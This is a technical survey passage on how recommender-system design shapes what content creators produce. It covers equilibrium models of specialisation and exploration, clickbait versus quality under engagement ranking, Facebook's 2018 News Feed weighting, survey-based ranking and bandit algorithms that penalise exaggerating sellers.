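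Allowing a recommender to sometimes show nothing can help stabilize what creators produce. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that if a recommender always shows something and treats creators fairly, which includes showing the best item most often, some markets have no equilibrium in which each creator settles on one item. Creators could then switch topics indefinitely, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Many recommenders also show items that don't have the top score, partly to learn more about users. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, study how this exploration affects creators who want as much exposure as possible. They represent a user's taste as a vector $c$ and creator $i$'s content as a vector $s_i$ of length 1. The chance that the user sees the content is

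$$p_i(c) = \frac{\exp(c \cdot s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(c \cdot s_j/\tau)},$$

where a higher $\tau$ means more exploration. When $\tau$ is large and there are $n$ creators, this is close to

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n\tau}\left(c \cdot s_i - \text{average score}\right).$$

When $\tau$ is large, the recommender explores more, and creators get the most total exposure by aiming at the average user, so they all make the same broadly appealing content. When $\tau$ is small, a slightly better match wins nearly all of a user's attention, so creators look for niches they can defend. In simulations using film and music ratings, Hron and colleagues found that creators had converged on the average by $\tau = 1$. A recommender that explores to serve unusual tastes may therefore discourage creators from making anything for those tastes.

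Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024), in *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, found a similar pattern when creators earn more from users who like their content more. In their simulations, making recommendations less random led creators to specialise more and left both users and creators better off.

### When creators specialise

Good content usually costs more to make. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, include this cost by letting creators choose the length of their content vector $p$ as well as its direction. The direction represents genre and the length represents quality. A user with taste $u$ values the content at $u \cdot p$, and the recommender shows each user whatever they value most. A creator's profit is

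$$\text{users won} - \lVert p \rVert^{\beta},$$

where $\beta \ge 1$ determines how steeply costs rise with quality.

Suppose one user likes only drama and another likes only comedy. Content worth $x$ to both has length $\sqrt{2}\,x$ and costs $2^{\beta/2}x^\beta$. Two pieces, one for each user, cost $2x^\beta$ in total. The costs are equal at $\beta = 2$. At $\beta = 4$, the combined piece costs twice as much as the two separate pieces, which encourages creators to specialise.

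For two equally large groups of users whose tastes differ by an angle $\theta$, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that creators specialise when $\beta$ exceeds

$$\beta^* = \frac{2}{1-\cos\theta}.$$

This threshold is 2 for the drama and comedy fans, whose tastes are at right angles, and 4 for groups whose tastes are 60 degrees apart. It rises without limit as the tastes become more alike, because one piece of content can then please both groups at low production cost.

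No creator can settle on a single piece of content in this model. If two creators tie for a user, either can win by raising quality slightly, and if nobody ties, a winner can save money by lowering it. In equilibrium, creators therefore choose at random from a range of content. With two creators and $\beta \ge 2$, one equilibrium places all content on a quarter-circle between pure drama and pure comedy, with radius

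$$r = \left(\frac{2}{\beta}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 4$, the radius is about 0.84 and each piece costs 0.5. Content with drama level $x$ and comedy level $y$ wins the drama fan with probability $x^2/r^2$ and the comedy fan with probability $y^2/r^2$. A creator on the circle therefore wins one user on average with any mix, for an expected profit of 0.5. Raising the length to 1 with an even mix would win 1.41 users on average, but it would double the cost to 1 and reduce expected profit to 0.41.

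Users don't necessarily gain from specialisation. In this equilibrium, each user gets 0.67 on average, compared with 0.8 at $\beta = 2$, where the two creators make no profit. Content of length below 1 is cheaper to make at $\beta = 4$, but creators who specialise compete less directly and keep the savings as profit. The creators also fail to coordinate. If one made pure drama and the other pure comedy at the same cost as before, each user would get 0.84. Jagadeesan and colleagues leave open how specialisation affects users' welfare in general.

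### How much competition costs users

Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?*, find a limit to these losses. Their recommender shows each user the $K$ items with the highest scores, and the user picks one. The user's benefit is the score plus a random part, such as how well the item suits the user's mood. Creators earn in proportion to the benefit users get from their content, which Yao and colleagues call engagement. The measure of loss is the price of anarchy:

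$$\text{PoA} = \frac{\text{best possible total benefit}}{\text{total benefit in the worst equilibrium}} < 2.$$

Users therefore always get more than half of the best possible total, and this guarantee holds approximately even when creators learn by trial and error. When users' choices involve little randomness, the guaranteed share rises slowly as the list gets longer, from 50 per cent with one item to 54 per cent with five. In small simulated markets with five creators, the worst results were higher, at 58 and 70 per cent.

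Randomness helps in this model because users choose after finding out which item suits their mood. When the recommender picks at random, as in the models of Hron and Acharya and their colleagues, it doesn't have that information.

The guarantee fails if creators earn from exposure alone. Suppose twelve casual viewers get 0.1 each from generic videos and nothing from specialist ones, while five enthusiasts get 1 each from specialist videos and nothing from generic ones. The recommender shows each viewer one video. One creator can make only generic videos, and a second can make either kind. If paid for exposure, the second creator makes a generic video, because the two creators then split all 17 viewers and get 8.5 each, whereas a specialist video would reach only the five enthusiasts. Viewers get 1.2 in total instead of 6.2. If paid for engagement, the second creator would make a specialist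 video, which earns 5 instead of 0.6. Yao and colleagues report that platforms use both kinds of reward, and that rewards for exposure are more common for new creators.

Their result requires engagement to match the user's benefit, which clickbait can prevent. The result also requires the recommender to know how well each item suits each user, apart from the random part of that fit.

### Making content for a mistaken estimate

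Wang, Xu and Li (2025), in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, study a recommender that has to estimate users' tastes from noisy ratings. If $R_j$ is a user's rating of item $j$ and $v_j$ is the item's content, the recommender chooses the estimate $\hat{u}$ that minimises

$$\sum_j (R_j - \hat{u} \cdot v_j)^2 + \lambda \lVert \hat{u} \rVert^2.$$

The second term is a penalty, known as regularisation, that pulls the estimate towards zero. A larger $\lambda$ makes the estimate less sensitive to noise in the ratings (lower variance) but moves it systematically away from the truth (higher bias).

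The penalty has a greater effect on tastes for which there is less evidence. Suppose a user has rated nine mainstream items and one niche item, and her true taste is 0.8 for mainstream content and 0.6 for niche content. Without noise, the estimate is

$$\hat{u} = \left(\frac{9}{9+\lambda} \times 0.8,\; \frac{1}{1+\lambda} \times 0.6\right).$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is $(0.72, 0.30)$. The penalty has reduced her estimated taste for mainstream content by a tenth and for niche content by half.

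If the recommender has only the ten items to choose from, the error does no harm, because it shows her a mainstream item worth 0.8 to her, which is the right choice. But creators who can change their content will blend the two kinds in the proportions of the estimate. Scaled to length 1, the blend is about $(0.92, 0.38)$ and is worth 0.97 to her.

That is better than a purely mainstream item, but content that exactly matches what the user wants, $(0.8, 0.6)$, would give her a benefit of 1. The recommender would score this content at 0.756 and the blend at 0.78, so it would rank the blend higher. The creator of the better content can regain her by switching to the blend, which raises the score but lowers her benefit. This counts as gaming, although the creator deceives nobody and may believe that the user prefers the blend. Wang and colleagues prove that in a market like this, with one user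 and $K$ recommendation slots, at least $K$ creators match the estimate in equilibrium, so the user sees only the blend.

Noise in the ratings makes the choice of $\lambda$ harder. Suppose the niche rating is equally likely to be 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low, while the errors in the nine mainstream ratings cancel out. Her average benefit is then:

| | Existing items only | Creators adapt |
|---|---|---|
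| No penalty ($\lambda = 0$) | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Penalty ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.80 | 0.95 |

With only the existing items, the recommender without a penalty misclassifies the user as preferring niche content half the time and shows her an item worth 0.6. The penalty prevents this. When creators adapt, overestimating her taste for niche content matters little because they still make a blend. The penalty then does more harm than good because it removes niche content she would have enjoyed.

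Wang and colleagues prove a more general version of this for users who prefer mainstream content. If content is fixed and the ratings are noisy enough, the smallest optimal penalty grows in proportion to the number of items. If creators adapt, the optimal penalty grows little faster than the square root of that number, so in a large enough market the recommender should use a smaller penalty than it would for fixed content. For users who prefer niche content, a small penalty is best in both cases.

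In their simulations with real ratings, the best $\lambda$ was also lower when creators adapted. With film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, it was 0.8 for fixed content and between 0.2 and 0.4 when ten simulated creators adapted. With Amazon video ratings, it fell from 0.4 or 0.5 to between 0.1 and 0.3. Tests with more creators, music ratings and another way of modelling content gave similar results, apart from two ties. The recommender still needed some penalty, because $\lambda = 0$ did much worse than the small positive values with adapting creators and real ratings.

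Collecting new ratings may not correct the error. Suppose the recommender discards its old data and refits its estimate after every creator has moved to the blend. The user's new ratings measure how much she likes the blend, but not whether she would like more niche content. The new estimate has the same direction as the old one, so creators have no reason to change. Like the examples in the previous section, this is a stable point that isn't optimal. To find the error, the recommender would have to show her content other than the blend it estimates she wants.

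### What creators know and what changes cost

In the model, creators can change their content at no cost, which is far from true of a film studio. If no creators adapt, the recommender should keep the larger penalty. Wang and colleagues place Netflix and Amazon closer to this case, and TikTok and YouTube closer to the case where creators adapt. But the estimate's errors can matter even if only some creators adapt, because when the recommender shows one item, a single creator who matches the estimate can take the slot.

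Creators also can't see the recommender's estimate of the user. Hron and colleagues note that YouTube creators have no access to the vectors that represent users or videos. Creators can see their view counts, their audience's age, gender and region, and what their competitors are doing, and they can experiment. Hron and colleagues consider it imperfect but reasonable to assume full knowledge for the few popular creators who attract most of the traffic.

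The case for low bias may be stronger when creators know the estimates in less detail, because averaging removes noise but not bias. Suppose many users share the taste $(0.8, 0.6)$, half with niche ratings that are too high and half with ratings that are too low, and a creator can only discover the average estimate. Without a penalty, the errors cancel and the creator aims for $(0.8, 0.6)$, which is worth 1 to each user. With $\lambda = 1$, the average is still $(0.72, 0.30)$, and the content made for it is worth 0.97.

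A penalty chosen for fixed content can therefore go from helping users to harming them as creators get better at matching the recommender's estimates of users. A more accurate estimate helps in both cases. Platforms may miss the penalty's shift from help to harm if they rely on ordinary A/B tests, which compare two versions of a recommender on different groups of users. Creators take time to respond, and a platform can't easily assign them to separate versions. Hron and colleagues suggest simulating creators' responses before releasing a new algorithm, although the result depends on the same assumptions about what creators know and can change.

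### Dividing the audience to reward quality

A recommender also affects how much effort creators put in. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026) treats recommendation as a contest in which each of $n$ creators chooses a quality $q$ at cost $q^\beta$. The recommender ranks the items by quality and shows the $k$-th item with probability $p_k$.

The best policy depends on whose quality matters. To maximise the quality of what users see, the recommender should always show the top item. To maximise the average quality of everything creators make, when $\beta > 1$, it should divide the audience equally among all creators except the last. For any weighted combination of the two aims, Golrezaei and colleagues prove that the best policy has the form

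$$p_1 \ge p_2 = \dots = p_{n-1} \ge p_n = 0.$$

The winner may get a bonus, the creators in the middle get equal shares, and the last gets nothing.

In an example with three creators and $\beta = 2$, competition drives expected profit to zero, so a creator's cost $q^2$ equals its expected share of the audience. If the winner gets the whole audience, a creator who beats each rival with probability $x$ expects a share of $x^2$ and therefore chooses quality $q = x$. Since $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, average quality is 0.5 and the best of the three items averages 0.75. If the top two creators share the audience equally, the expected share becomes $x - x^2/2$. Average quality rises to about 0.56, but the average quality users see falls from 0.75 to 0.62.

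With 99 creators, the difference is much larger. Users see an average quality of 0.67 if the winner takes everything and about 0.10 if all but the last creator share equally. Average quality across all creators is 0.02 in the first case and about 0.10 in the second. Users benefit only from what they see, so winner-take-all looks much better for them.

This advantage depends on ranking by true quality and creators having the same costs. If the recommender ranks by a biased estimate, winner-take-all gives the whole reward to the creator who best matches it, as in the market with one user and one slot. Winner-take-all can also reward gaming instead of quality.

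A platform may also have its own reasons to show worse content. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) analyses a platform funded by advertising. Even with complete information, the platform does best by recommending some content that makes the viewer worse off, because the exposure motivates its creators to produce more, and their content attracts more attention.

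## Clickbait and quality under engagement ranking

The creators in the previous section competed by choosing a subject or improving their work. Most can also make content more engaging without making it better, for example by adding a sensational headline. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) studies creators who can combine quality and gaming tricks in the same piece of content. The platform in the model ranks content by engagement, such as clicks, comments, shares and viewing time.

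### Why quality and tricks rise together

In the paper's main example, a creator chooses a level of quality $q$ and an amount of trickery $z$. Engagement, the user's benefit and the creator's cost are

$$M = q + z, \qquad u = q - \frac{z}{t} + \alpha, \qquad c = q + \gamma z.$$

Here $t$ is the user's tolerance for tricks and $\alpha$ is the benefit of content that took no effort. The effort that tricks require, $\gamma$, is below 1, so tricks raise engagement with less effort than quality does. Immorlica and colleagues have Twitter in mind. A platform that counts every retweet also rewards posts that people share to criticise them. Adding a few offensive words to a post takes less time than checking its facts.

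The platform excludes any item with a negative benefit, because the user would refuse it, and shows each user the remaining item with the highest engagement. The creator of the chosen item earns 1, and every creator bears the cost of making their own item.

Suppose $t = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Creators reach for tricks first because they are cheaper. Up to $z = 0.5$, the user puts up with them even if the content has no quality at all. After that, each extra unit of trickery drives her away unless the creator adds a unit of quality, so the least quality that keeps her is

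$$q = \max(0,\; z - 0.5).$$

A creator who wants to beat a rival's score therefore has to raise both clickbait and quality. An item with $z = 1$ needs $q = 0.5$, and an item with $z = 1.5$ needs $q = 1$. The result might be a carefully researched article under a lurid headline.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that, in equilibrium, an item with more tricks never has lower quality than one with fewer, provided that tricks take effort or money and all users tolerate them equally. If tolerance varies, this still holds among items aimed at the same kind of user, but not necessarily across the whole platform.

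The result depends on users knowing what they will get before they accept an item. In the first section's example, the reader with back pain could not tell from the headline that the article was thin. A supplier who can fool her this way does not need to add quality along with the bait, unless bad experiences eventually make her leave the platform.

### When tricks cost more

As in the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, creators choose at random from a range of content. Let $C(z)$ be the cost of $z$ tricks plus the quality needed to keep the user. With $P$ creators, the probability that a creator uses at most $z$ tricks is

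$$F(z) = \min(1,\; C(z))^{1/(P-1)}.$$

With two creators, this makes the probability of winning equal to the cost, so every choice in the range earns zero on average. Neither creator spends more than 1, the value of winning.

If tricks are free, a creator can spend the whole 1 on quality, and the most ambitious item has $q = 1$ and $z = 1.5$. If tricks cost half as much as quality, the most ambitious item has only $q = 0.5$ and $z = 1$, because half the budget goes on tricks. The averages for what the user sees are:

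| | Quality | Tricks | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement ranking, free tricks | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0 |
| Engagement ranking, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Random recommendation | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ranking by quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.17 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that, if all users have the same tolerance for tricks, the average quality of the content they consume falls as tricks take more effort. They suggest that platforms could therefore improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would reduce the effort creators need to game them. In this example, however, the user's benefit stays close to zero because creators match the extra quality with extra tricks.

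### When random recommendation is better

Random recommendation gives creators no reason to make an effort, so the user gets basic content worth 0.5. Engagement ranking leaves her with almost nothing, because creators add tricks until she is barely willing to stay. When all users have the same tolerance for tricks, random recommendation is better for them whenever basic content has some value ($\alpha > 0$), and both systems give them zero benefit if it has none. When users have two different levels of tolerance, either system can be better.

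Ranking by quality would serve the user best, but in this example it produces engagement of 0.67, compared with 1.83 under engagement ranking with free tricks. A platform that earns money from engagement would be reluctant to switch.

That can change if users differ widely in how much trickery they tolerate. Creators then have to aim at one group, and they invest little in quality because each group is a small part of the audience. Immorlica and colleagues construct a market with many such groups in which ranking by quality produces more engagement than ranking by engagement.

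### A test on Twitter data

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between quality and tricks in survey data from 1,730 Twitter users. The data come from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), an audit of Twitter's ranking. Participants answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised feed and the top ten in a chronological one. Immorlica and colleagues measured a tweet's trickery by how angry readers thought its author seemed, on a scale from 0 to 4, and its quality by its number of favourites.

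Angrier tweets had slightly more favourites. The rank correlation between anger and favourites was 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For political tweets alone, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.14 respectively, and for other tweets they were 0.05 and roughly zero.

These results fit the model but give it little support, because favourites are a form of engagement. If people favourite a tweet because it is angry, the same correlation would appear even if angry authors put no extra work into quality. The test also doesn't address the cost of tricks or the comparison with random recommendation.

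### Facebook rewards comments and reshares

In January 2018, Facebook announced a new ranking for News Feed, its main feed. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*, described the aim as making it "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, used internal documents to report how the company scored these connections. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30. According to the documents, Facebook also had a business reason for the change, because likes, comments and reshares had fallen during 2017.

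Under Facebook's new ranking, a long argument could earn a post as many points as a friendly conversation. In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the ranking favoured divisive posts. One BuzzFeed post about things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

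Political parties described similar pressure. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80 per cent, and blamed the new ranking. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

The documents are good evidence that suppliers made these complaints, but weaker evidence that the ranking caused the change in their posts. BuzzFeed lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so it had a reason to object. Partisan content didn't guarantee success, since the right-wing site Breitbart lost 46 per cent.

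Outside data from Poland only partly support the parties' account. According to a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), the analytics firm Sotrender found that parties' negative posts became more likely to attract many shares after 2018. But the opposition party Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, and the governing Law and Justice party's main page became more positive after the change. Sotrender looked only at official pages, so it would have missed attacks made through other accounts.

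A larger study suggests a different kind of adaptation. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) uses 193 million posts from pages and groups that about 1,100 American users followed. It estimates that the 2018 change raised the political share of these posts by 15.5 per cent in its first year, while the number of political posts barely changed. The paper attributes this to Facebook filtering out non-political content. But the data cover what pages posted, not what users saw, so pages may have posted less non-political material. Other events may also have contributed, and the figures don't show whether political posts became angrier.

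The ranking could also have promoted extreme content even if suppliers had changed nothing. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) argues that people with extreme views comment more, so giving comments more weight makes the content those people read more visible.

Anger doesn't always increase engagement. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025) examined six million Facebook posts by 97 media organisations in six countries and found that negative posts received less engagement. The data run from 2020 to 2024, mostly after Facebook had stopped rewarding angry reactions, so they can't show what increased engagement in 2018. In an experiment reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), increasing people's exposure to hostile political posts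 made them angrier but did not significantly change how often they reshared or favourited posts.

### What Facebook changed afterwards

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that Facebook originally gave all its new emoji reactions, not only the angry one, five times the weight of a like. Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to four times that of a like in 2018, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, and to zero by October 2020. Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

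The 2018 formula also rewarded posts that seemed likely to attract comments and shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. Facebook reduced this reward for civic and health content in spring 2020, after tests showed that this limited false content. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, resisted a broader change if it would materially reduce interactions. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2021 Facebook stopped promoting political posts on the basis of predicted comments or shares.

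Removing a reward worked better than penalising individual posts. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered harmful, but Nieman Lab reports that some scores reached a billion, so a post could still reach the top of the feed after its score was halved.

Facebook later made news in general less visible. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) found in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* that reactions to posts by 40 American news organisations fell by about 78 per cent over those years, although the organisations didn't post less. Reactions to 21 non-news pages rose. Low-quality news lost the most, but reliable outlets lost reach too. After Meta ended the policy in January 2025, reactions to news increased again, especially for low-quality sources.

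### Ranking by satisfaction and quality

Immorlica and colleagues treat ranking by quality as an ideal. In practice, platforms estimate quality with paid raters, classifiers and surveys.

Short trials can make these measures look worse than they are. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed some quality measures, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, the group viewed about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and begun to rise.

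Recent survey-based systems have improved both satisfaction and engagement. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system that asks randomly chosen viewers how well a short video matches their interests and predicts how everyone else would answer. When the new model identified a video as a match, it was right 63.2 per cent of the time, up from 48.3 per cent with the previous method. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent.

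The choice of survey question also matters. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people on a large social media platform how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. The 63,708 answers, collected in 18 countries, were better at predicting whether people came back the next day than answers about interest or whether a video was worth their time. Ranking with this signal also increased engagement and content quality in a 14-day test. But the question measures what keeps people on the platform, and someone may expect to return for videos they wish they watched less.

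*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a more direct test of satisfaction. A model trained on questionnaires improved both questionnaire answers and seven-day retention in a test on 5.1 per cent of a platform's traffic. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) adds a correction for bias in satisfaction data. Its week-long tests showed further gains in retention, viewing and interactions such as likes, but these behavioural measures might rise without people becoming more satisfied.

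All these trials show that platforms can choose better from existing content. Like other short A/B tests, the trials provide little evidence about how creators would respond.

### How suppliers can adapt to the new target

Suppliers can target the model that predicts survey answers. Meta trains its survey model on the main ranking model's existing predictions, so a trick that raises predicted engagement may also raise predicted satisfaction. Fresh surveys can correct this if viewers notice the trick and the model learns to recognise it. That may be difficult, since one platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's answers.

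Random surveys make it harder for organised groups to vote for their own content, because the platform chooses whom to ask. In contrast, people can report or hide posts whenever they like, and some do so to hurt opponents. But a supplier can still exploit surveys by making content that earns a good rating before the viewer discovers what is wrong with it. For example, a video promising a false cure for back pain might do well in a survey that appears as soon as it ends.

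Survey design can remove some of these opportunities. People tend to answer 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which makes it hard to tell good content from acceptable content. Kim and colleagues instead gave participants ten coins to divide among posts according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed, so giving more to one post meant giving less to another.

Ranking posts by what users say they want can also create new incentives for political suppliers. In the Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues found that this kind of ranking reduced angry and partisan content but might favour posts that agreed with the user. A party could respond by flattering its own supporters instead of attacking its opponents.

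Suppliers are already paying attention to these changes. Eight days after Meta announced its survey system, *Meta’s New Reels Algorithm Prioritises “True Interest” Over Engagement* (Lakhani, 2026) discussed the implications for marketers who had built their strategies around engagement. The article does not show that suppliers have found a way to game the system.

The model above can show how accurate a new target needs to be. Suppose the platform ranks by $q + sz$, where $s$ is the credit that its imperfect measure of quality still gives to tricks. Ranking by engagement corresponds to $s = 1$, and ranking by true quality to $s = 0$. Because a unit of quality costs 1 and raises the score by 1, tricks are the cheaper way to raise the score only when

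$$\gamma < s.$$

If tricks cost 0.5 and the new measure reduces $s$ to 0.4, creators stop using them, and the user's average benefit rises to 1.17, the same as under perfect ranking by quality. If better tools then reduce the cost of tricks to 0.3, creators start using them again and the user's benefit falls almost to zero. The platform could restore the benefit by reducing $s$ below 0.3, but it would have to keep improving its measure as the cost of tricks fell.

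## Recommenders that learn while suppliers adapt

The clickbait models in the previous section assumed that the platform could tell how engaging each item was before ranking it. In practice, the platform has to show an item to users to learn how good it is, and suppliers can influence what it learns. But the platform also deals with the same suppliers repeatedly, so it can decide how often to show their items based on their past behavior.

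### Learning by trial

Researchers usually model this kind of learning as a multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In each round, the learner shows one of $K$ items and observes the result for that item only. A learner that always shows the item with the best record so far may miss a better one, but one that keeps trying every item shows users a lot of poor ones.

A common method, UCB (short for "upper confidence bound"), gives each item the benefit of the doubt. It adds a margin to the item's average result and shows the item with the highest total. In one version, after $n$ results in a run of $T$ rounds, the margin is

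$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n}}.$$

With 50,000 rounds, the margin is about 0.47 after 100 results and 0.05 after 10,000. The recommender therefore tries untested items but shows them less often if their results are poor.

The regret of good bandit methods grows roughly as $\sqrt{KT}$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. With linear regret, which grows in proportion to $T$, the learner still loses as much per round at the end as at the beginning.

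### A seller that picks its own click rate

*Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2023) studies a "strategic click-bandit", in which the learner first announces its algorithm. Each seller, wanting as many clicks as possible, then writes a description, which determines the item's click rate $s$. The post-click reward $m$ is a fixed property of the item, and the learner observes it, with some noise, only when a user clicks.

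The learner wants clicks on good items, but it also wants descriptions to match what the items deliver. One way to write this is

$$u(s,m) = sm - 5(s-m)^2.$$

The first term is the average reward per showing. The second is a penalty for misleading people, which could represent damage to the platform's reputation, and the 5 is a chosen weight on that penalty. Without the penalty, the learner would do best if every seller had a click rate of 1. With it, the ideal click rate is $s^*(m) = 1.1m$, so the learner benefits from slight exaggeration by sellers.

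Suppose the best seller has a reward of 0.8 and its rival has 0.7. The best seller's ideal click rate is 0.88, which gives the learner

$$0.88 \times 0.8 - 5 \times 0.08^2 = 0.672.$$

If the seller writes a description that raises its click rate to 1, the learner gets $0.8 - 5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.6$. The rival can offer the learner at most 0.51, with a click rate of 0.77.

Now suppose the learner has every click rate and reward, and always picks the seller that gives it the highest utility. It will still pick the best seller at a click rate of 1, because 0.6 is more than 0.51. The seller therefore chooses 1, and the learner loses 0.072 per round, or 3,600 over 50,000 rounds. A learner that always picks the highest reward does no better. More data can't help either learner, since both already have every click rate and reward. They lose because they keep picking the seller even when it exaggerates.

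Competition helps only if the rival is nearly as good as the best seller. In this example, the rival's reward has to exceed about 0.76 before it restrains the best seller at all. If the rival's reward were 0.78, the best seller would reduce its click rate to about 0.96, and the learner would still lose 0.033 per round.

### Dropping sellers that exaggerate

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm called UCB-S, which adds a threat. The learner ranks sellers by their rewards alone, with the usual margin, so a higher click rate doesn't improve a seller's rank. It also tracks click rates, and permanently drops any seller whose click rate clearly doesn't fit its reward. If the data are consistent with click rates from $\underline{s}$ to $\overline{s}$ and rewards from $\underline{m}$ to $\overline{m}$, the learner drops the seller when

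$$\underline{s} > \max_{m \in [\underline{m},\, \overline{m}]} s^*(m) \quad \text{or} \quad \overline{s} < \min_{m \in [\underline{m},\, \overline{m}]} s^*(m).$$

In other words, no plausible reward would justify any plausible click rate. A seller that uses its ideal click rate has at most a 1 in $T^2$ chance of being dropped by mistake. If the learner drops every seller, it picks sellers at random for the remaining rounds.

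The learner takes time to detect exaggeration. With 50,000 rounds and results that match the averages, it needs about 6,600 showings to drop the seller with a reward of 0.8 and a click rate of 1. If that seller chooses a click rate of 0.94, it exaggerates half as much and lasts about 27,400 showings. A seller that expects to appear in all 50,000 rounds can use a click rate of about 0.92 without being dropped. The learner then loses about 0.01 per round, compared with 0.072 when sellers face no threat of being dropped.

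Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a general version of this. In every equilibrium, the best seller's click rate exceeds the ideal by at most an amount of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{K \log T}{T}},$$

which shrinks as the number of rounds grows. Weaker sellers can exaggerate more, roughly in proportion to how far their rewards fall short of the best. The learner soon stops showing them, so it never collects enough data to catch a modest exaggeration. This does little harm because few users see these sellers. To make them more honest, the learner would have to show them more often, which would cost users more.

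Total regret in every equilibrium is at most of order $\sqrt{KT \log T}$. No algorithm can guarantee better than order $\sqrt{KT}$, so UCB-S is close to the best possible. But the guarantee is weaker when there are many sellers. Leaving constants aside, $\sqrt{KT}$ is about 450 for four sellers and 50,000 rounds, or 0.009 per round. For 40,000 sellers over the same number of rounds, it is about 45,000, or 0.9 per round, which is more than the best seller in the example is worth.

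### Sellers that learn from being dropped

Real sellers are unlikely to calculate an equilibrium, so Kleine Buening and colleagues also simulated sellers that learn by trial and error. Four sellers had rewards of 0.75, 0.725, 0.7 and 0.675, and all began with a click rate of 1. The simulation ran for 20 epochs of 50,000 rounds, and after each epoch every seller moved its click rate in the direction expected to bring it more clicks.

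Over ten runs, the best seller settled close to its ideal click rate of 0.825. The other three stayed above their ideal rates, with weaker sellers further above, as the theory predicts. When the learner used ordinary UCB, all four sellers kept their click rates near 1 and regret remained high.

UCB-S did worse than ordinary UCB in the early epochs because it eliminated the exaggerating sellers and then had to choose at random. The sellers could learn from being eliminated because they were all reinstated in the next epoch. If elimination were permanent, sellers that learn by trial and error would have no chance to try again, and users would keep getting random recommendations.

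Each seller also had to keep the same click rate for a whole epoch. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave open whether UCB-S works against sellers that change their descriptions partway through. Such a seller could delay detection by first building an honest record. If the seller with a reward of 0.8 used its ideal click rate for 25,000 showings and then raised it to 1, the learner's averages would take about 17,000 more showings to reveal the change, compared with 6,600 for a seller that exaggerates from the start. The learner could give recent results more weight, but it would then have less evidence for each decision.

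### Why creators' effort fades

The click-bandit treats an item's quality as fixed, but creators who regularly publish new videos or articles can also change how much effort they put into them. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* that standard learning algorithms give these creators less and less reason to make an effort.

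In the model, the learner assigns each arriving user to a creator before seeing the creator's latest content, so it must rely on past quality. A creator earns 1 for each recommendation and pays $p^c$ to make content of quality $p$. Creators value a recommendation in the next round only $\delta$ times as much as one now, where $\delta < 1$.

One standard algorithm, Hedge, recommends a creator with a probability that rises with the total quality of the creator's past content. The learning rate $\eta_t$ determines how strongly past quality counts. It typically falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$, which keeps the learner from overreacting to individual results. If the learner picks at random in a share $\gamma$ of rounds, Hu and colleagues prove that quality in any equilibrium is at most

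$$p_t \le \left(\eta_{t+1}(1-\gamma)\,\frac{\delta\,(1-\delta^{T-t})}{1-\delta}\right)^{\frac{1}{c-1}}.$$

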